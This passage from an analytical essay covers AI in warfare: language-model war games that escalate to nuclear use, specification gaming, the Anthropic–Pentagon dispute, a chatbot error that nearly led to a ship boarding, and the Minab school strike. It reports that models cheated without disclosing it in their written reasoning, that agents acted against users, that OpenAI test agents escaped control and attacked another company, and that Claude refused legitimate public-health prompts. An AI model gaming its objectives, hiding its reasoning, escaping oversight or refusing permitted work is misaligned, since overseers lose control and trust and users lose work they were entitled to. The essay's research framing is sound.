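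The base model is GPT-4 before it was trained to follow instructions and avoid harm. It once generated the words "We have it! Let's use it" to justify a nuclear attack. Some of its strikes may still have been close to random, because a program choosing blindly from 27 actions would pick any given one 3.7 percent of the time. All five models are obsolete. The most useful result today is the difference between the two versions of GPT-4, because it suggests that training can prevent most of this behaviour.

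In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. The models played the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

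Payne ran 21 games, with 329 turns in total. Tactical nuclear weapons, which armies would use on or near the battlefield, appeared in 95 percent of the games. In 76 percent, at least one side threatened a strategic strike, the kind that could destroy the other country. Neither side chose any of the eight options that conceded something to the opponent. The mildest option they used, a return to the starting position, made up 6.9 percent of choices.

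All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and in the other two cases GPT-5.2 chose a lower level, which a rule that simulates accidents raised to the maximum. A critic of the press coverage summed this up in an accurate but absurd headline, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* than by AI decision. Even King's College London, Payne's own university, said that models had threatened nuclear strikes in 95 percent of scenarios, while the paper reports that they used nuclear weapons in 95 percent of games.

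Time pressure changed GPT-5.2's behaviour more than any other factor did. Without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its games and lost every game against another model. With a deadline, it used them in every game and won 75 percent.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne's rules explain part of this. Each turn, the player who chose the more escalatory action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores, and a large enough lead ended the game. On Payne's scale, a nuclear signal such as an alert scores 125, tactical nuclear use 450 and the smallest concession −5. If one side sends a nuclear signal and the other makes the smallest concession, the first side gains territory from a gap of 130. If the other side uses tactical nuclear weapons instead, it gains territory from a gap of 325. The models saw verbal descriptions of the options rather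 than the scores, but they could see who was gaining territory. Both sides' forces suffered losses, but the game treated all-out war as mutual destruction only if both sides chose it in the same turn.

The models were playing a game that favoured escalation, and GPT-5.2 lost when it held back, so they were not gaming the rules as the boat program was. The 95 percent figure is partly a result of that design. Payne's games had no human players, so nobody knows how often people would have used nuclear weapons under the same rules, though Payne cites an earlier experiment in which language models were significantly more aggressive than human participants in a simulated US-China crisis.

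But the rules didn't specify that territory was worth a nuclear war. A sensible adviser would have questioned that assumption, and the models' failure to make even a small concession is worrying regardless of how the games were scored. A government that gave a model a badly chosen goal might get the same result.

Comparisons within the study are more informative than its overall rates, because all three models faced the same scoring. The effect of deadlines on GPT-5.2 is too large to be explained by chance. But the deadline games also had different plots, such as a threat to the regime's survival, and Payne acknowledges that the study can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the plots. A better test would run the same crisis many times with and without a deadline, make nuclear use costly for both sides, and have teams of officers play it too.

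The models' written reasoning is weaker evidence. Payne collected about 780,000 words of it and treats it as a record of machine psychology. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their written reasoning, so this reasoning may leave out what led to a decision.

If the games resemble real decisions, they do so most when officers ask a model for advice. Payne told Axios (*AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios*, 2026) that "No one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but that language models already advise human strategists. A model that recommends restraint in a planning exercise but escalation when an officer types "we have until noon" could be dangerous without controlling any weapon. The games show that this can happen with some models in some scenarios, but they can't show how often it happens in real staff work or whether officers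 would follow the advice.

### Weapons review and the resort to force

If Hamilton's drone had existed, killing its own operator would have been a disaster for the Air Force, but probably not a breach of the rules on targeting, which mainly protect civilians and enemies who can no longer fight. A drone that learned to avoid vetoes would have been a bigger legal problem, because the Air Force would have relied on the operator's veto to meet its duty under Article 57 to call off attacks on civilian sites.

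A weapons review under Article 36 should find such a fault before anyone uses the weapon. Reviewers have to predict what a weapon will do to judge whether its normal use would be lawful. Specification gaming makes that hard because it often appears only in conditions nobody tested. Testing GPT-5.2 in 300 games without deadlines would have given reviewers a precise estimate of its restraint only when it had no time pressure. They would need to vary the time pressure, cut communications and give the system tasks it can't complete. Even then, a state could argue that a model which only gives advice needs no review.

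Escalation also raises the question of whether a state may use force at all, which comes before humanitarian law. Article 2(4) of the UN Charter bans the threat or use of force against another state's territory or political independence. Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence against an armed attack. Rivera and colleagues list both among the standards for judging escalation. In one of their games, GPT-3.5, playing a country called Red, ordered a full nuclear attack on Purple, which had acquired nuclear weapons. Its reasons were to remove the threat and "establish Red's dominance in the region". A government that followed such advice would break the Charter, because acquiring a weapon is not an armed attack and Article 51 does not allow force to gain dominance.

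Threats can be unlawful too. In one of Payne's games, Gemini threatened to launch its nuclear weapons at the enemy's "population centers". The International Court of Justice said in 1996 that a threat to use force is illegal if using that force would be illegal.

Accidents are harder to deal with legally. In Payne's game, a player who suffered one knew it was an accident, but the opponent saw only the escalation. Lawyers disagree about whether an unintended strike counts as an armed attack that allows a state to defend itself, but a government with ten minutes to decide would probably treat it as one.

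### Motives and institutions

A critical security scholar would notice that the AI is the one acting in these stories. In Hamilton's account, the system "started realizing" that the operator was in its way. The account doesn't mention who wrote the reward, bought the drone or decided that it could fire without approval. The Axios headline said that AI "really likes" using nuclear weapons, and *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) describes coverage of "bloodthirsty" AI systems.

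Payne calls Claude "A Calculating Hawk" and Gemini "The Madman", and presents such descriptions as observation, not anthropomorphism. But the instructions for one of the two leaders described him as unpredictable, cunning and dramatic. Payne illustrates Gemini's style with several remarks about the value of unpredictability, and a footnote attributes one of them to Claude playing that leader. Some of the unpredictability evidently came from the role. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and that the differences between models persisted. That is good evidence that the models behave differently, but weaker evidence that they have personalities.

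Lucy Suchman argued more broadly in *The Uncontroversial 'Thingness' of AI* (2023) that even controversies about AI can strengthen the idea that it is a single thing with its own agency, an idea that helps to attract investment. She asked critics to look at particular techniques, where people use them and what effects they have. A related complaint is that attention to language models distracts from older targeting software.

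Technical researchers could easily meet the objection to their language. They could say that training made actions that raised the score more frequent, and that in the drone story's simulator, attacks on the operator raised it. This version keeps the warning and makes it easier to ask who chose the score. AISI does something similar when it defines cheating as breaking the limits of a task, without necessarily implying an intention to deceive. By contrast, *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a research group that tests AI agents, lists 44 cases in which agents "deliberately" acted against their users' intentions, and scores how far each agent "knowingly" went. A record of actions alone can't prove that an agent acted deliberately or knowingly.

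The claim about attention is less convincing. The drone story led The War Zone to ask about the reward, the missing lock and the off switch, all questions about the designers. Tests like Gray Swan's identify the companies whose models cheat. The critics are right that such tests don't cover why an army wants an agent or whom it will target.

Critics also need their own account of failures that no designer or user wanted. Asking whom a system serves helps explain Lavender, whose users knew about its errors and kept using it, but does little to explain the boat, since circling in a lagoon served nobody. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that in July 2026 OpenAI agents being tested escaped the company's control and attacked another AI company. Critics can still ask who decided to run that test and with what precautions,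 but the answer won't explain why the agents attacked.

Some social scientists' descriptions come closer. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that complex, tightly connected systems, such as nuclear power stations, will sometimes fail even when everyone does their job. Diane Vaughan's study of the Challenger disaster described how NASA gradually came to accept warning signs as normal. Rivera and colleagues cite a study of war games by John Emery, who also criticised the American casualty software. He found that heavily computerised games were more likely to lead to nuclear use, perhaps because players did not feel the weight of their decisions.

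These accounts help explain why an organisation might build and trust a dangerous system, but they are less useful for predicting what the system will do after a repair. In Perrow's accidents, small faults combine in ways that nobody foresaw. In specification gaming, every part may work as designed, and when someone blocks one way of getting a high score, training or search can find another. To predict what the system will find next, an investigator has to ask which remaining actions would raise the score.

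Critics could ask the same question about institutions. One Lavender user told +972 that he added names to the tracking system when attacks fell off. If commanders judge a unit by how many targets it produces, its officers have a reason to find more, whether or not they use AI. A measure becomes less reliable once people start aiming for it, a problem economists call Goodhart's law. An army would make this mistake with both its officers and its software if it rewarded the officers for the number of targets and the software for the officers' approvals, and a more accurate classifier would not fix either incentive.

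## Anthropic and the Pentagon: the reliability argument

Researchers had already studied how far an army can trust a language model when the question came up in a contract negotiation in early 2026 between Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the US Defense Department (which now calls itself the Department of War). Anthropic refused to let the department use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The department barred the company from its supply chain, and Anthropic sued.

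### The refusal and the blacklisting

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the undisputed facts. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic had loosened its usual terms for them, allowing work such as offensive cyber operations, but kept the two bans. In July 2025, with the bans in force, the department signed an agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million.

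That autumn the department asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth met Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" and gave it three days to agree. If Anthropic refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without limits.

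Amodei refused on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. A formal designation followed on 3 March, based on a four-page memo in which Under Secretary Emil Michael called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

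OpenAI announced a deal with the department within hours of the ban. The part of the contract that OpenAI published allowed the department to use the models for all lawful purposes, but barred it from letting them direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. The department could therefore loosen part of that limit by changing its own policy. In a leaked memo to staff, Amodei called the deal's safeguards "safety theater". According to *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), by May the department had recruited OpenAI and other companies to take over Anthropic's role.

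Hegseth had used two different laws, so Anthropic had to bring two cases. In August Lin struck down one designation, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors, finding that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In late November Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought the full court would probably agree. Unless it does, the department can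 keep Claude out of its own systems, while Lin's ruling leaves other agencies free to use it.

Neither court had to decide whether Claude was good enough to control a weapon.

### The argument from insufficient reliability

Amodei's case against supplying Claude for fully autonomous weapons has four premises:

1. A fully autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person, so nobody can catch its mistakes in time.
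2. Today's most advanced models make too many mistakes for that job and lack the judgement of trained soldiers.
3. The safeguards that could make up for this do not yet exist.
4. A company should not knowingly sell a product that endangers soldiers and civilians.

The first premise is close to a definition, and few people would reject the fourth. The second needs evidence. In his statement, Amodei gives no error rate and does not say what rate would be low enough. The department did not dispute in court that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, or that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. The simulated war games and Gray Swan's cheating tests also support the premise, but none of them tested a weapon. The premise covers only "frontier AI systems", not the much simpler software in ships' guns that have shot down missiles automatically for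 decades.

Whether a weapon makes "too many mistakes" also depends on how many soldiers would make in its place. If soldiers attack the wrong target 2 times in 100 and a model does so 5 times, the argument favours using soldiers. If a later model does so only once, the same reasoning favours using the weapon, and withholding it could lead to more deaths. Amodei largely accepts this. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons "may prove critical for our national defense", and said Anthropic had offered to help the department make them more reliable.

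An average error rate could still mislead a buyer. If 1,000 drones each have an independent 1 percent chance of choosing the wrong target each day, about ten will do so daily. If all 1,000 run the same model and share a fault that appears on one day in 100, the average is the same, but on that day every drone chooses the wrong target. Soldiers seldom all make the same mistake at once, so a buyer can reasonably demand a lower error rate from the model than from soldiers.

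A perfectly reliable drone would obey an order to fire on a crowd, which soldiers can refuse. This objection to autonomous weapons would remain however much the technology improved. In a January essay, Amodei called for "bright red lines" on autonomous weapons and surveillance to prevent "AI-enabled totalitarianism". His February statement did not use this objection in its case against the weapons, perhaps because a department that wants weapons to work would find an argument about reliability more persuasive.

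### Surveillance that works too well

Amodei's objection to domestic surveillance depends little on AI making mistakes. US agencies can legally buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Each record reveals little, but AI can combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. Suppose, using invented figures, that an analyst needs two hours to compile a file and software can do it for ten cents. Files on 340 million Americans would then take 340,000 analysts a year, while the software would cost $34 million. A better model would make the files more complete, so the harm Amodei describes grows as reliability improves. Edward Bridges made a similar complaint about police cameras that had never misidentified him.

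A promise to obey the law can't resolve this objection, because Amodei's complaint is that the law permits too much. The promise is a stronger safeguard in the case of weapons, since the law already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish fighters from civilians.

Amodei made one argument about surveillance errors, warning in an email to the department that Claude might collect "more information about U.S. persons than the user intended". Better software could solve that problem, but the main objection would remain.

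The ban protects only Americans. Anthropic supports AI for "lawful foreign intelligence", so the ban would not have protected Ahmad Zaidan, the journalist in Pakistan whose phone the NSA's classifier ranked so highly.

### Who decides what is lawful

The department has said it doesn't intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. It objected to a supplier having a say. Hegseth told Amodei that other vendors "would never hold any veto power" over the department. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, Thayer (2026) argued that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a vendor creates by reserving control over lawful military uses.

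The best evidence for this view is Michael's account of a meeting in December 2025. He said Anthropic's leaders told the department that it would have to call them in real time for an exception to a ban. That would be unworkable with missiles a few minutes away. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage terms.

The appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during an operation. On the evidence before Lin, Anthropic could not cause this deliberately, because it cannot see, change or switch off a model once the department has it. But a model may still refuse what Anthropic trained it to refuse after delivery, and it may refuse legitimate requests too. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude rejected some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency.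 The department could look for such refusals in the tests it runs before approving a model.

Michael's memo unintentionally supports Amodei's second premise. It described AI models as "acutely vulnerable to manipulation" and Claude as a "black box" that might contain hidden biases. The department later conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other black-box models. If Claude is too unpredictable for a planning system, it is hard to see why another company's model would be safe in a weapon that fires on its own.

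A supplier's limits cannot replace compliance with the law of armed conflict, which requires the state and its commanders to verify targets and spare civilians, whatever the contract allows. An army could respect both of Anthropic's bans and still bomb from a list that its officers barely checked, as Lavender's users described doing. Anthropic also had no technical means of enforcing the bans and could not see how the department used Claude. The bans were a promise that it could enforce only if it somehow learned of a breach. This undermines the department's claim about a veto and means the bans were a weaker safeguard than they sounded.

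The limits could still help a court or a weapons reviewer. Once a manufacturer has written that its model is not reliable enough to choose targets, a commander who lets it choose them can hardly call the resulting deaths unforeseeable, and a reviewer would have to explain why the manufacturer was wrong.

### What safety engineers would demand

Heidy Khlaaf is a safety engineer at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West compare AI companies' methods with those used for nuclear plants and defence systems. Engineers in those fields decide how much risk of a dangerous failure is tolerable, then must show that a design stays within that limit. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI companies have replaced this approach with vaguer methods and have used talk of an arms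 race to justify lower standards for military AI.

"Not reliable enough" could be replaced with a number, as in established safety standards. IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics, requires a protective function at the highest level to fail less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing this by testing alone would take about 30,000 trials without a failure, by the 3/*n* rule. Anthropic has to train a replacement for Claude because it cannot update it like ordinary software, so the trials would start again with each new model.

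Regulators expect aircraft systems whose failure would cause a crash to fail less than once in a billion flight hours. Demonstrating this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without a failure. Engineers therefore also depend on backups and on designs simple enough to analyse. Nobody can yet analyse a large language model that thoroughly.

*Mind the Gap* (2024), by Khlaaf, Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, goes further and questions whether armies should build on commercial models at all. Developers train these models on vast amounts of public text, which includes personal data that could help an army find people, and an enemy could plant misleading text in it. Both papers predate the dispute, but they imply that Anthropic's bans were too narrow. Amodei's statement lists intelligence analysis and operational planning among Claude's existing uses, and errors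 in either can kill people.

Soldiers would also fail a test that allowed only one error in 10,000. If a model made half as many mistakes as tired officers, keeping it out of use until it met an engineering standard could lead to more civilian deaths. But someone would first have to show that the model was that reliable under the conditions of a particular war, and no public evidence comes close to showing this.

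### Objections to the purpose

A critical security scholar might reply that all this accepts the war and only argues about the quality of the tools. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on the Pentagon's Maven project because they thought Google "should not be in the business of war". Lucy Suchman and other academics wrote a letter supporting them and asking Google to promise not to weaponise its technology. Amodei, by contrast, opened his statement by backing the use of AI to "defeat our autocratic adversaries", and Claude had reportedly become part of Maven.

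This criticism is largely fair. Anthropic banned two uses that the department said it had no plans for, and allowed the targeting support that officers already used. But it had never claimed to oppose military work, and a company that refuses all such work gives up any say in how armies use AI. After Google let its Maven contract lapse, Palantir, a data-analysis company, developed the system further.

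Anthropic's narrower refusal ended much the same way, with competitors taking its place. This is some evidence that a cooperative supplier cannot restrain a customer that has other vendors. Employees may have more influence if they act across companies. In the week of the deadline, more than 100 Google workers asked for similar limits on their own company's models, according to Fortune (2026).

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

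In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a US intelligence report warned that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. The report was wrong, but the US military drew up plans to intercept the ship and came close to boarding it. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources. According to Raw Story's *US military chaos as AI chatbot 'almost started a war'* (2026), an analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific had asked a chatbot to analyse the ship's manifest.

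Neither of Anthropic's bans would have prevented this, whichever chatbot the analyst used, because the ship was foreign and people made the decisions.

Many headlines blamed a "hallucination", the usual term for a false statement that a language model presents as fact (TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* is typical). A model produces plausible text, and an entry such as "steel tubes" could plausibly refer to a gas pipeline or a uranium centrifuge. Calling the error a hallucination suggests that the remedy is a better model. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* notes that older, lower-end chatbots are especially prone to such errors.

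A better model could still be wrong in most of its warnings, because ships carrying nuclear weapons parts are very rare, as were the couriers SKYNET was used to find. If 1 ship in 10,000 carries such parts, and a chatbot catches 99 percent of those ships but wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest, only about 1 percent of its warnings are correct. Cutting false warnings to a tenth would raise that share to only 9 percent.

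The phrase "failure to verify" shifts attention to the people. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) blames the analyst for misidentifying the cargo. Boarding a ship is not an attack, so the targeting rules on verification don't directly apply. But the law of naval warfare lets a state at war search neutral merchant ships only if it has reasonable grounds for suspicion, and an unchecked chatbot answer is weak grounds. A second analyst could have read the manifest in minutes without seeing the chatbot's answer. A commander might treat the search itself as the check, but a search is dangerous if the crew resists or a Chinese warship is nearby.

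A critical scholar might call this institutional credulity and ask why so many people found a false report believable. During a war with Iran, officers were probably expecting news of nuclear smuggling. In 2002, without any chatbot, most US intelligence agencies concluded that aluminium tubes bought by Iraq were for centrifuges, although Energy Department experts correctly thought they were for rockets. Institutional credulity explains why checks fail even when someone has the correct answer, but it is too general to predict which report will get past them. It can also exaggerate the failure, since the ship was never boarded and some check may have worked.

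Investigators could test all three descriptions by asking the same chatbot the analyst's question 100 times, giving the manifest to analysts who had not seen the chatbot's answer, and finding out whether the report's readers knew that a chatbot was involved. Until they do, "failure to verify" seems the most useful description of the near-boarding. Intelligence agencies receive false leads from people as well as machines every day, and their procedures are supposed to catch them before anyone sends a boarding party.

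## The Minab school strike

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, American cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran, during lessons and killed more than 150 people. The US had failed to verify the target, which its databases still listed as part of the neighbouring naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces.

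Many people blamed AI within days because the US military had planned its strikes with Maven, a system Palantir took over after Google dropped it. Later evidence indicates that the wrong label was years old and came from people, but some officers seem to have trusted Maven to catch such mistakes. Its maker says that was not the system's function.

### What is known and what is still secret

The fullest public investigation comes from the Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which the UN Human Rights Council set up in 2022 to look into Iran's crackdown on protesters. Its September 2026 report also accuses the Iranian government of crimes against humanity. The mission relied on interviews, satellite images, videos, analysis of the munitions and official Iranian statements. YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026) quotes its finding that the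 school building "was the intended point of impact", so the missiles were not strays aimed at the base next door. Two missiles hit the school a short time apart, the first on the lower floor and the second on the upper floor, where children had moved. Weapons specialists identified them as Tomahawks, which no one in this war except the United States appears to have.

Amnesty International UK's *New investigation demands accountability for deadly US strike on school* adds that guided weapons directly hit 12 other structures in the IRGC compound. That pattern suggests that planners had a list of buildings on the site and that the school was on it.

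The best estimate of the death toll seems to be about 156, because the counts by Minab's prosecutor, independent investigators and the UN mission agree to within a few people. The prosecutor counted 156 dead, including 120 pupils, and the independent investigators counted 157, including 123 children, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). In September the UN mission reported more than 150 dead, including about 120 children (Global Issues, *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians*, 2026), though its chair had said more than 168 in March (UN News, 2026). Iranian state media reported 168 dead, most of them children, according to *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (The New Indian Express, 2026), but 168 children and 14 adults according to KEYT, an American television station. One of the two outlets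 may have mistaken the total for the number of children.

The US military has also investigated but has published nothing. In March an unnamed official said that a preliminary assessment had found the United States at fault, according to OPB's *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (2026). In April investigators sent their findings to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. An official attributed the later delay to a need to look further into failures that went back years, KEYT reports. In May Central Command's head, Brad Cooper, conceded that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile. Lawmakers demanded the findings in July, according to Stewart and Ali's *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (2026). In mid-September the Pentagon still had not released them, The New Indian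 Express reported.

Most of what outsiders know about the inquiry comes from officials who spoke to Bloomberg. Torpey (2026) summarises their account in *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*. According to the officials, some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States had hit the school, although President Trump blamed Iran in March. The public has not seen the target file, any legal review of it or a record of what Maven showed its users.

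### From a database entry to a strike

The label came from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which supplies the armed forces with intelligence on foreign militaries. The agency had not updated its database since at least 2013, according to *Kill Chain*, Kevin Baker's essay on the strike in Artificial Bureaucracy.

The site then changed, and anyone comparing old and new satellite images could have noticed. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017, according to a Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). An image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. But The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had focused on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and given Iran's navy a lower priority.

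Torpey reports that an analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but logged remarks about them in a system with no connection to the main targeting database, so the people who planned the strike never saw the remarks. If the systems had shared data, or if such a remark had forced a review of the entry in the main database, the school would probably have been removed from the target list.

Central Command built its target package from the DIA's data, according to Newswav's *Trump claims ignorance as Pentagon admits US missile struck girls school*. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) explains that the command normally keeps a list of fixed targets, compiled over decades, which military lawyers scrutinise. The lawyers would have removed a school from the list, but they could only judge the description in front of them. A web search could have corrected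 that description, since the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps and in Iranian business listings.

Reviewers recheck the planned targets a day or two before an attack. If they notice something odd, they normally ask for computer-vision software to compare images of the site. It is unclear whether anyone did so at Minab. The order of these steps is itself a weakness, because software that might detect a new wall is used only after a person becomes suspicious.

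Planners also loaded the site into Maven with other candidates, and the system listed it as a recommended target for the first day. Maven could have flagged the entry as old, but apparently it didn't. No specialist in preventing civilian harm looked at the site either. The Pentagon's teams for this work had shrunk by roughly 90 percent, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, a pace that left less time for further confirmation, according to Bloomberg's sources.

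Somebody could have caught the mistake at six points: the new images, the analyst's remarks, a web search, the final review, a warning in Maven and a look by a civilian-harm specialist. Six independent checks, each with a 50 percent chance of catching a wrong label, would all miss it less than 2 percent of the time, but some of these checks never took place, and reviewers who all start from the same database entry are not independent.

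### A stale label

The database already labelled the Minab school as military. The label was probably right when somebody entered it, because the school had once been part of the IRGC compound, but it stayed the same after the building's use changed. Nothing made public so far shows that a perception error occurred, in which an image classifier receives a picture of a school and outputs "barracks".

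Labels of this kind go out of date at a steady rate. Suppose that 1 percent (an invented figure) of the buildings on a target list change use each year. The chance that a label is still correct after *n* years is then 0.99*ⁿ*, or 88 percent after 13 years, so about one entry in eight would be wrong. A program that ranks targets by military value will rank an outdated entry as highly as a current one unless its designers make it account for the entry's age.

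A better classifier would have helped only if someone had run it on a recent picture of the school. The usual accuracy test would also have missed the error if the testers had taken their ground truth from the DIA's database, because they would have marked "military facility" as the correct answer for the school. The closest technical term is distribution shift, since the world had changed after the data was recorded, but engineers mostly use it for cases where a model is given unfamiliar inputs. Maven's input at Minab was a familiar kind of record that contained false information.

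Maven or the other software may still have contributed to the strike. Maven's ranking may have moved the school up the list, or its screens may have made the entry look better supported than it was. Only the unpublished inquiry could show whether either happened.

### Maven and the case against speed

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 because its analysts could not keep up with the video from surveillance drones. Jack Shanahan, a general who oversaw the project, said the analysts were spending 80 percent of their time on mundane tasks. In Baker's account, Palantir spent years turning Maven into a platform for planning strikes, and an Army corps tested it from 2020 in exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Twenty soldiers using Maven handled as much targeting work as about 2,000 people had done during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. By 2024 the stated goal was 1,000 targeting decisions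 an hour, or one every 72 seconds for each of the 20 soldiers.

Before Maven, users moved data by hand between eight or nine programs. Maven put everything on one screen, where users can turn a point on the map into a formal detection in three clicks. In the Iran war, according to Klare, it combined radar signals, satellite and drone images and intercepted communications, then proposed which unit should strike a target and with what munitions. Maven uses computer vision for detection. Palantir added language models only in late 2024, to summarise documents and answer questions.

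Baker argues that the slow steps were where people noticed that a category no longer fitted the case. Meetings and reports that looked like waste gave someone the chance to object. During the invasion of Iraq, British officers led some shifts in the allied air operations centre. They worked under stricter rules and reconsidered strikes more carefully, and a study by the American officer John Fyfe found no friendly-fire incidents or significant collateral damage on their shifts. This suggests that slower decisions helped, but they may explain only part of the result, since the stricter rules may have ruled out the riskiest strikes.

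Another of Baker's examples weakens the case against speed. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during the Kosovo war. CIA analysts had tried to locate a Yugoslav supply agency from outdated maps and picked the wrong building. The State Department knew that the embassy had moved there, but the military's database of facilities had not been updated. Several reviews missed the error because each relied on the one before, and the strike went ahead even though an analyst had phoned in doubts that night. The bombing closely resembles the Minab strike, and it took place 18 years before the Pentagon set up Maven.

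Speed can explain only the last few days before the Minab strike. By then the label had been out of date for about a decade, long enough for even the slowest check. More time for approval would have saved the school only if somebody had used it to look at a new source.

### Who or what failed

Albergotti's sources, who include former military officials, blame the people who gather intelligence and study satellite images. They think AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, because it can take in far more information than the analysts could. This is plausible, since a program can easily search the web for every address on a list, but Maven's record is a reason for some caution. According to Air Force Times, Pentagon data published in 2024 showed that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, and less than 30 percent in bad conditions, compared with 84 percent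 for human analysts. The figures are old, though, and a painted playground on a clear day is easier to recognise than a camouflaged vehicle.

Albergotti wrote in March that the rush to blame AI had turned out to be wrong. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg for its September report partly contradicted this, saying that some people at Central Command had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag stale records or contradictions in the intelligence. Why they expected this is unclear.

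Specialists in human factors distinguish errors of commission, in which people follow a machine's bad advice, from errors of omission, in which people miss a problem because the machine raised no alarm. The experiments on automation bias among military cadets tested for errors of commission. The users at Central Command seem to have made an error of omission, and their system may have had no alarm for such a problem. So it can be true both that analysts got the label wrong and that Maven's users trusted it too easily.

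Palantir told Bloomberg, Torpey reports, that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting gaps in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was the cause. Two people who know its contracts agreed that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data. This is probably an accurate description of the contracts, but it leaves out the design of the software. It is not known whether Maven displayed a 13-year-old entry the same way as one from last week. If it did, users had no cue to doubt the older entry. Palantir has since added a check of this kind, which shows that one was technically possible, though American courts generally don't let a jury treat a later repair as proof of earlier negligence. A critical security scholar would add that several former senior officers now work for Palantir, some with high-level clearances at Central Command's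 headquarters. This may make the line between supplier and customer less clear in practice than it is in the contracts.

In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) holds the Defense Department responsible as an institution. Crootof cites a US strike on a medical facility in Afghanistan in 2015, which killed at least 42 people, and another in 2021 that killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The government called them a "tragic incident" and a "tragic mistake". This history makes it hard to treat Minab as a new kind of accident, but it doesn't show whether Maven made such an accident more likely. That would require comparing error rates with and without Maven.

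### Error or recklessness

The United States accepts the duty to take precautions in attack as customary law, according to Lawfare, and its revised manual presumes that a school is civilian unless the information indicates otherwise. That presumption alone might not have protected the school at Minab, because the planners had information indicating it was military. The legal argument is therefore about whether they did everything feasible to check that information.

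Orenstein (2026) analysed the strike in *When Intelligence Fails*, published on the website Just Security in March, when only press reports of the preliminary inquiry were available. Orenstein gives the inquiry's core finding as a targeting error caused by outdated DIA coding, and argues that the law of armed conflict requires the military to take the strike seriously so that it can learn, reform and prevent the next failure. Calling the strike an error does not make it lawful, because a mistake is excusable only if a reasonable commander could have made it after the feasible checks. The building could not move and had been on a target list for years, so checking a recent satellite image and searching the web were clearly feasible.

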